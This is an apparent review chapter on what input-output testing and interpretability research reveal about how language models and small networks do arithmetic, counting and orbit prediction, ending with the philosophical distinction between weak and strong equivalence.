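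Random resampling is a version of the same test that takes less work. When 50 rows are resampled with replacement, any given row is missing about 36% of the time, so a term that depends on one row should become unstable. Li and colleagues use resampling to detect overfitted formulas. They also fit the constants on one part of the data and check the formula on another. When a formula fits poorly, they add or replace a piece of it if it is stable and rewrite it if it is unstable.

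A term that disappears when one row is removed may still describe something real, since the model did give the reply in that row. Querying nearby inputs can test this. If 69 + 693 produced the odd answer, then 69 + 692 and 70 + 693 would show whether the failure extends further.

### Looking for disagreements

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare disagreements. If a surrogate is wrong on one input in 1,000, an investigator needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95% chance of finding an error. But a formula takes almost no compute to evaluate, so the investigator can evaluate it for all 998,001 pairs in the addition range and query the model where the result looks implausible. The published formulas give negative answers for 70 + 500 and 223 × 500, so querying the model on those two problems would probably be enough to refute them.

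When two surrogates fit equally well, the best queries are those on which they differ most. The model's answer to 933 × 981 could eliminate at least one of the multiplication formulas at complexity 10 and 11. An investigator can add such counterexamples to the data and search again, much as L* uses the answers to its equivalence queries. The $3/n$ bound requires random inputs, so deliberately chosen ones don't count towards it.

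### Three baselines

A formula's score means little until the investigator knows what simpler descriptions would score.

The simplest baseline for a surrogate formula is a lookup table. For counting, a list of 12 answers was shorter than the formula and just as accurate. For addition, the equivalent is $x_0 + x_1$ with a list of exceptions. Suppose the data contain one error of 600 and eight of 100, which is consistent with the published losses. Listing the large error and four of the small ones would reduce the loss to about 860, below the published formula's 1,009. The list can't predict the model's errors on new sums, so a formula that describes a real pattern should beat plain $x_0 + x_1$ on held-out inputs.

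A second comparison uses the correct formula plus noise. The investigator subtracts the correct answers from the model's answers, shuffles the resulting errors among the inputs, adds them back and repeats the search. Shuffling keeps the size of every error but destroys any connection with the numbers in the question. If the errors had no such connection, the real data would give a lower loss than all of 19 shuffled versions only one time in 20. For the Llama addition data, this comparison would take two to five hours. The published formula might well fail the test, because a pole can fit an error of 600 almost as easily on one row as on another.

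The third baseline is a flexible fit, such as a small neural network or a large set of decision trees, trained on the same rows. If it predicts new answers much better than the formula does, the formula has missed a pattern. Wang and colleagues used a recurrent network this way to check their programs for rock-paper-scissors. If neither the flexible fit nor the formula predicts the model's answers better than the correct answer does, the model's mistakes may be unpredictable from these inputs, or the sample may be too small to show the pattern.

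In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They set a floor for the scores by predicting that nothing would change, and a ceiling by training a small network on the true positions and velocities. Some agents earned high rewards even though their networks' predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. For one model trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were essentially uncorrelated. Success at a task was therefore poor evidence that the network had learned the task's dynamics.

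### Five laws from one network

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies these tests to a transformer that predicts planetary orbits. The model has 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999.

That figure should also be compared with a baseline. According to the published errors, predicting that a planet stays where it is would explain about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's. The transformer clearly predicts orbits well, but Kepler could also do that before Newton explained orbits with a law of force.

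To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. This force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They then used PySR to search for a formula that reproduced the network's predictions from $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$. They ran the search five times, each on 1,000 randomly chosen points, and got five different formulas.

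| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Some of these formulas barely count as laws. In the simulations, a planet has at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass in solar masses, the second formula is constant to five decimal places and the third is erratic. For a planet of $10^{-5}$ solar masses, changing the mass by one part in 10,000 shifts $0.48/m_1$ by nearly five radians, most of a full cycle. A search can use such a term to fit individual points, as it used the sine of 933 in Llama's multiplication data.

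### Why the oracle matters

Five strange formulas alone could mean that the search was bad, since PySR might have had the wrong operators, too little time or too few points. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with an "oracle", a simple predictor that is given the true state of each system, including its masses, positions and velocities, but not Newton's formula. It predicts the force at each new point from the two most similar states in the training data. When PySR searched the oracle's predictions with the same settings, it found Newton's law on all five samples.

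The oracle checks the method, as a known function in the wrapper does. It shows that the data, operators and search were good enough to find Newton's law in predictions that roughly followed it, so the transformer's predictions must have differed from the law by more than the oracle's small errors.

However, the oracle had information that the transformer largely lacked. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. They also trained a version on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motion should reveal more about both masses. For that version, the search returned $m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong. A stronger control would give a fresh network the same positions and labels as the transformer.

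All five of Vafa and colleagues' samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned transformer, with fixed weights. The network therefore computed one function throughout, and the search found five poor approximations to it. The unstable formulas are good evidence that this function has no short expression in $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ with the allowed operators. They can't show that the network switches between laws, or that it contains no information about forces, so Vafa and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

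Another of their experiments supports the main finding without using formulas. They fine-tuned the network separately on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the true state. After fine-tuning, its predictions often differed for orbits with similar states and were often similar for orbits with different states.

### The same test on language models

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so this method requires more access than a black box allows. For commercial language models, Vafa and colleagues put the examples in the prompt instead. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five simulated planets, with 450 positions each. For ten positions per orbit, the prompt included the strength of the force, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to predict the outcomes for the remaining positions.

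Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not recover Newton's law. These formulas were simpler than those for the transformer, but Vafa and colleagues caution that this may be because there were fewer solar systems.

The prompt contained enough information to solve the task. The masses stay the same within an orbit, so the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the Sun is constant. In the published example, this product is about 0.0212 for both visible outcomes, and dividing it by the squared distance at any other position gives the missing value. The models would have had to find this pattern without being told that the outcomes were forces. All three models date from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

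### Two replies

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. In the released network, the best linear readout of position from the token vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

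Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the network could see. They tested what it had learned with linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to a network's activations. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for force rose to about 0.999. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately.

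This shows that a transformer can represent forces without having Newton's law built in, but the short context does much of the work. For a small time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. A network that sees only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ has little left to compute except $a$, which is the force per unit of mass. The simulations were also simpler than the originals, with a single planet and the same central mass every time, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

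Given the Keplerian result, if a surrogate search fails to find Newton's law, the network may still have a general rule. A network that continues an ellipse follows a valid rule, but a search restricted to masses and distance might never find it.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit experiment's result to the test itself. They repeated the experiment and found that a linear probe on the original network's activations predicted forces with a correlation of 0.91 across 50 new test sets. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. The activations had changed most in the deeper layers, where they carried less information about speed and distance. The fine-tuning data also contained only one stellar mass, so training did not reward the network for preserving information about other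 masses.

If this is right, the five strange formulas describe a network that fine-tuning had damaged. Any surrogate fitted after fine-tuning describes the altered network, and an investigator needs separate evidence to apply it to the original. But Internò and colleagues did not recover Newton's law exactly either, because their formula for the probe's output contains a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that depends on distance and the star's mass. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83, well below the 0.999 in Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network. The original transformer probably contained partial information about forces, which input-output tests after fine-tuning could not reveal.

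## What the insides of models show about arithmetic and counting

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its activations as it works on a problem and change them to see how the answer changes. Most of the arithmetic studies below used open models with six to eight billion parameters that had to answer immediately. They are an imperfect match for the Llama formulas, which describe a one-billion-parameter model that could write up to 250 tokens before answering.

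These studies repeatedly use probes, ablation and activation patching. Probes are the formulas fitted to activations in the orbit experiments, and they can also test for quantities such as the tens digit of a number. Ablation switches off part of the network by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Activation patching copies activations from one prompt into another. For example, if a researcher replaces a model's activations for 57 with those for 12 while it is working on 57 + 34, the answer should move from 91 towards 46. A probe shows only that information is present, while ablation and patching test whether the model uses it.

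### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right. In all three, the activations for a number $a$ are close to a linear combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

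Each cosine and sine pair places the number $a$ on a circle, and increasing $a$ by $T$ takes it around once. Combined with the straight line for $a$, the circles form a kind of helix. To add two numbers, a model could add their positions on each circle, as we add hours on a clock. For 36 + 59, this gives the following fractions of a turn.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring full turns | Property of the sum |
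|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | about 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which here means copying activations for a number into another prompt. Patching in GPT-J's real activations raised the score of the corresponding answer by 8.34, and patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The increase was 6.13 for the nine directions in which the activations vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable terms.

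In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, but they suspect it uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer, so that model probably uses other methods as well.

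A model that uses circles to add can tolerate noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line closely to GPT-J's number activations ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual MLP neurons in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic arithmetic operations. They concluded that the models rely on many narrow heuristics instead of one general procedure.

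When Llama-3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds strongly because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every answer in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or when the answer leaves a particular remainder on division by some number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make 158 the most likely token.

Patching identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs that accounted for 96% of Llama-3 8B's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 3,200 for each operation. An automatic test classified 91% of these neurons as heuristics. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type cut accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy fell more on the problems that the heuristic covers than on others.

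The researchers chose the types of heuristic by hand and counted a neuron as an example of a type if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the expected pattern. A different list of types might have led to a different description.

Both studies also ran their main patching experiments only on problems that the models answered correctly, whereas distillation depends on the wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues briefly examined failures and found that the heuristics gave the correct answer a smaller total boost than on problems the models got right, even though slightly more heuristics applied to the failed problems on average.

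### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified interpretable features in the model's activations and linked them into circuits. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths that together produce the answer, 95. One estimates the sum. The other determines the last digit, with the help of a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5.

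When asked how it got 95, the model described column addition with a carry. It presumably learned that explanation from text written by people. Because the description is itself an output, an investigator with only black-box access could easily mistake it for evidence about the mechanism.

Anthropic cautions that its method captures only part of what happens inside the model, so the two paths don't fully explain even this one sum.

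### Whether these accounts conflict

Anthropic's account fits the helix quite well. The last-digit path serves the same function as the period-10 circle, and the rough-size path serves the same function as the period-100 circle and the straight line. But the two findings come from different models, so the match could be looser than it looks.

The helix and the heuristics seem harder to reconcile, because one study describes an algorithm and the other concludes that there isn't one. The best evidence that they mostly describe the same computation at different levels comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They found that addition in Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

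The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds to every tenth sum, which makes it a heuristic, or narrow rule, in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. It also pushes the activations in a particular direction on the period-10 circle. The pushes from its whole group add up to the position of the correct sum, so the group's combined effect can be described as a rotation.

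Some questions remain open. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one model, while Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on GPT-J, the helix did worse than the nine main directions of variation when the task was to multiply a number by 1.5 or divide it by 5. Number activations therefore probably contain some structure that the helix misses. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which compares candidate explanations with a model's answers and internal states, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

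The circular codes are widespread. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found nearly equivalent wave patterns in different model families, and reduced some models' arithmetic errors by strengthening the pattern. At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, deviates from the pattern, according to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

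### Counters inside models

Anthropic's researchers have also studied a counting task that models learn without anyone assigning it. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end. If lines are 80 characters wide and the current one has reached 75, an eight-letter word won't fit. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to know how many characters each token has and keep a running total.

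Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether the next word will fit on the current line. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in its activations, with different features responding to different stretches of the curve. Attention heads twist the curve for the current position against the one for the line width, which gives an estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the next word. The researchers confirmed this account by intervening on the activations, and also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count. An outsider could check such a sequence with a few queries but would be very unlikely to find it by chance.

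*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up by the company T-Tech, found features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models. Software-generated labels for these features often did not reflect their role in counting.

A model whose internal counts lie closer to an ideal helix doesn't necessarily count better. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of training a small set of additional weights to improve a model's line breaks. Training on the task itself left an average error of 4.6 characters and hardly changed how well the counts fit the helix, with $R^2$ rising from 0.18 to 0.19. Training the activations to follow the helix raised $R^2$ to 0.34 but left an average error of 7.3 characters.

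Dai and Fan tested whether models keep a count of repeated items in a list. They copied a model's activations for the last 8 to 12 items of a list in one prompt over those for a list in another, without changing the text. If the activations contain the count, the model should continue from the first list's total. gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Copying activations between lists of the same length changed nothing. The models therefore keep a count that affects their answers, though copying the activations often failed to set it exactly.

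Studies differ on what goes wrong when a model miscounts. Dai and Fan could not read the exact count from any part of the network once the list was longer than the model could handle. Other studies found the right count inside models that gave the wrong answer:

- *RepProbe* (2026) tests a model on videos of up to 20 repeated actions. A linear probe recovered the count from the final layer much more accurately than the model reported it, while the model's answers clustered on a few favourite numbers.
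- *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for repeated tokens.
- Ait Hou and colleagues cite work on counting letters in which the correct count appears in the early and middle layers and later ones suppress it.

Both kinds of failure probably occur, depending on the model and the task, and it should be possible to tell them apart from the model's answers. If the count becomes imprecise, the errors should spread out as the list grows. If the model has the count but converts it badly into an answer, particular wrong numbers should recur, as they did in the video task.

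According to *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models use another mechanism when they reason in writing before answering. They find one relevant item at a time, update an internal state, and read the total from the finished list. Switching off the attention heads that find the items raised the failure rate by 100 percentage points in both models. Switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it by 36.7 points in one model and 56.7 in the other, so only part of the increase is specific to the selected heads. This mechanism is more relevant than a one-pass count to a formula fitted to answers that follow written reasoning.

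### What each mechanism would leave in the answers

Each account of addition predicts certain mistakes. The table shows what could happen to 36 + 59 = 95 if only one part failed.

| Part that fails | Likely wrong answers | Where the errors should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Last-digit path | 94, 96 and other near misses | With or without a carry |
| Rough-size path | 85, 105 | With or without a carry |
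| Carry | 85 | Only in sums where a carry is possible |
| Code for a tens digit | 65, 115 and other multiples of ten away | With or without a carry |

An answer of 85 could come from several of these failures, so an investigator has to look at which questions produce it. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for GPT-J. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The low answers weren't significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that forgotten carries don't explain them.

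The outputs were enough to reject the first mechanism, but suggesting a better one required looking at the model's activations. The neurons that contribute most directly to the answer raise and lower the scores of possible answers in repeating patterns, most often with a period of 10. When the correct sum is 95, they also raise the scores of 85 and 105. The scores tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why 85 is a more common mistake than 105.

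*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a mechanism for carry errors in longer sums. The model estimates a "carry potential" from the columns to the right of the digit it is writing. If the next column adds up to $r_1$, the one after it to $r_2$ and so on, the potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

The model adds random noise to the potential and rounds down to get the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, the potential is 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, so a little noise doesn't change the carry. For 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and a little noise can push it below 1. Bolton and colleagues report that errors in ten-digit sums do cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. In their data on two-digit multiplication, the same model fitted worse than a flat line ($R^2 = -1.74$).

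The one-column lookahead described earlier, in which a model guesses whenever the next column adds up to 9, makes a different prediction. For example, 147 + 255 and 149 + 259 have potentials of 1.02 and 1.08. The lookahead procedure would get the first digit wrong half the time in both. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the noisy carry would fail on 34% of sums like the first and 5% of sums like the second. An investigator could compare the two explanations with a few hundred queries and no access to the weights.

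The absence of a pattern in a model's errors is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding internal component. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits usually have the right parity because the model represents odd and even more reliably than the exact digit, but they haven't yet tested this inside the model. Feucht and colleagues found two parity neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and switching them off shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Llama-3.2-3B's multiplication errors, however, showed no parity effect. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differ.

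Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary addition, and then converting 14 into February. A formula fitted to correct answers to such questions would instead contain a remainder on division by 12. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from this question into ordinary sums, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. For offsets of up to a year, it got 82% of the month questions right, and most of its mistakes came where the answer runs past December. When the model named the wrong month, patching still recovered the right sum in 63% of cases. The pattern of errors suggests that the model fails at the conversion step, but outputs alone couldn't show that it had reached 14.

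### From digit errors to digit circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used a model's wrong answers to decide what to look for inside it. They gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers each to Llama-3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a typical mistake would be 633 or 823 rather than 831 or 834.

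If the model stored each number as a single quantity with some noise, near misses should be the most common errors. Levy and Geva also tested this idea on comparisons between numbers that differ in one digit. Stored this way, 121 and 122 would be much harder to compare than 121 and 221. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds, so closeness in value made little difference.

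These results suggested that the model represents each digit separately. A model that stored whole quantities but made mistakes writing out the answer might produce similar errors, so Levy and Geva trained probes on the models' internal representations. The probes learned to place each digit $d$ on a circle at an angle of $36d$ degrees, using most of the numbers up to 2,000, with 200 kept for testing. On average across the layers after the first few, the probes got every digit right for 91% of test numbers in Llama-3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely got above 20%, and probes for the whole number at once stayed below 1%.

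Llama-3 groups digits into tokens and Mistral doesn't, so the base-10 code doesn't simply reflect how the software splits the text.

Finally, they changed the digits represented in layer 3 of Llama-3 8B while it completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Reversing a digit's direction on its circle adds 5 modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should turn it into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time when they changed the hundreds digit, 10% for tens and 15% for units. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a similar change to a linear code for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time. About half of the answers were at least close to the target.

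The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the intervention succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may store the number in more than one way, or may pass on some information before layer 3. The model also only had to repeat a number in this task, so the result supports the explanation for the errors in long sums but doesn't show that faults in the digit circles caused them.

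The digit circles also overlap with the helix. The helix's period-10 circle represents the units digit. On its period-100 circle, 47 lies at about 169 degrees, while a tens digit of 4 lies at 144 degrees on its own digit circle. The two angles always differ by less than 36 degrees, so a probe for one would pick up much of the other.

### Two networks that give the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They found that two networks could reach perfect accuracy in different ways. Both networks place the numbers around a circle. The difference is easier to see with a modulus of 12, which puts neighbouring numbers 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face.

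The Clock algorithm adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is the same as 30 degrees, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: total angle | Pizza: line through the centre | Pizza: distance from the centre |
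|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

The last two rows show the Pizza algorithm's weakness. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another.

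The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm can use absolute values instead, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, which converts the angle of the line into the angle of the answer. A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock, and one whose attention the researchers fixed at a constant learned the Pizza.

For one circle with angular step $w$, the two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

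$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The correct answer has the highest score in both, except when the extra factor is zero. That factor depends only on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart in several ways.

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how the score responds to small changes in the internal vectors for $a$ and for $b$. Only the midpoint matters in the Pizza, so the two responses should match. The similarity was 99.37% in the Pizza network and 33.36% in the Clock network.
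- **Distance irrelevance** measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs that are equally far apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.
- **Circle isolation** keeps one circle and removes the rest. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between $a$ and $b$. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

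Both networks answer all 3,481 possible questions correctly, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. The first and third tests require access to the network's internals. Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of the answers, so an investigator could approximate it through a service that returned enough token probabilities. An investigator might also recognize a poorly trained Pizza network by its errors on nearly opposite numbers.

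Later work questions how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which combines several approximate remainders to identify the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also finds that the networks' final scores tend to share a structure, though their intermediate layers differ. Internal measurements still distinguish the two networks, but whether they use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

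*Counting in Small Transformers* similarly identifies two strategies for counting. One compares the items in a sequence with each other, and the other compares them with a stored set of symbols. The size of the network's layers partly determines which strategy is available.

### A sine in a formula is not a circle in the model

The sine in Llama's published addition formula is not good evidence of the circular representations found inside models. Its period is about 6.28 because the search allowed no other, and none of the studies of addition found such a period inside a model. The term is also probably there only to fit a single reply.

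A model may represent numbers on circles even if the formula fitted to its answers has no sine. If it adds by rotation and always reads off the right number, it returns $a + b$, and the best formula for its answers is $x_0 + x_1$. GPT-J's tendency to be wrong by exactly 10 is a much better clue to a period-10 code, and an investigator can find it from the answers alone.

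## What input-output evidence can establish about mechanism

The Clock and Pizza networks show that even a complete record of a system's answers may not reveal its algorithm. Philosophers and psychologists debated this problem long before language models existed, because they could observe what people did but not the steps behind it. Inferring a mechanism from queries requires first inferring the whole function from a limited number of them, then inferring the mechanism from that function. More queries of the same kind make only the first inference safer.

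### Two gaps

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example by the philosopher Owen Flanagan that contains both gaps. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns them unchanged. The obvious rule is that it repeats its input, but for 6 it returns 126. This formula fits all six answers:

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n.$$

The product is zero for the first five inputs, so those queries could not reveal it. The sixth query did, and a seventh can test the new formula, which predicts 727. The programmer then explains that the computer actually adds $2n - n$ to the product instead of $n$. No query could have revealed this, because the two versions give the same output for every number.

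There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and a sample of 50 covers 0.006% of them. The sums run from 200 to 1998. If any pair could receive any of those 1,799 answers, more than $10^{2{,}600{,}000}$ functions would agree with all 50 examples. An investigator can still test every pair, since 810,000 queries at one per second take a little over nine days. Ten-digit numbers form $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, which would take 2.6 million years to test at a million queries per second, so any conclusion about them depends on a sample.

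Suppose the model has answered every question correctly by the end of the nine days. It might look up each answer in a table of 810,000 sums, add column by column and carry, or feed both numbers into a circuit that computes $x_0 + x_1$ in one operation. All three mechanisms would produce the same record, and no untried three-digit sums remain that could distinguish them.

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, points out that the first gap exists in every science. An unlimited number of theories fit any finite set of observations, including theories in which the Earth is flat. Scientists reject most of them because a theory that needs a new adjustment for every observation explains nothing. Held-out tests apply the same standard to surrogates, but they can't separate $n$ from $2n - n$, because neither ever needs adjusting.

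### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, which is what input-output equivalence means here. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. This requires, according to Buller, that every intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, and that corresponding states occur in the same order. By this definition, adding $n$ and adding $2n - n$ are only weakly equivalent. Flanagan was willing to accept both as explanations of a computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about what the computer does between input and output, so at most one can be true.

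Comparing steps requires deciding what counts as a step. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Newell and Simon, who studied human problem solving, that an analysis is superficial if the essential work happens inside one of its basic operations. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ is an extreme case because PySR counts the plus sign as a single node, and everything an account of the mechanism would have to explain happens inside that node.

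### How one representation can imitate another

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because a suitable change in the processes that operate on a representation can make up for a change in the representation itself.

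The proof divides a theory into three operations. $E$ encodes a stimulus $S$ as an internal state, $T$ transforms that state, and $D$ decodes the result into a response. The response is therefore $D(T(E(S)))$. Now choose a different set of internal states and a function $f$ that matches each old state with its own new one. A computer must be able to reverse $f$. Then define

$$E^{*} = f \circ E, \qquad T^{*} = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^{*} = D \circ f^{-1}.$$

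When the new operations run in sequence, each $f^{-1}$ cancels the $f$ before it:

$$D^{*} \circ T^{*} \circ E^{*} = D \circ f^{-1} \circ f \circ T \circ f^{-1} \circ f \circ E = D \circ T \circ E.$$

Two systems can compute differently and still respond identically to every stimulus, so nobody could tell them apart from their answers. For example, one adder might store 3 and 4 and add them to get 7. Another might store each number $x$ as $f(x) = 2^x$, so 3 and 4 become 8 and 16. It would then multiply these to get $128 = 2^7$ and report the exponent, 7.

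The main condition is that the new representation preserves every distinction the old one made. Anderson's example is a task in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. One model rotates a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright. The other stores a list of statements about the letter's lines and changes the stated angle by the same small steps. Because each step in one model has a counterpart in the other, the two can also predict the same reaction times, as long as the imitating system is fast enough to do any extra conversions.

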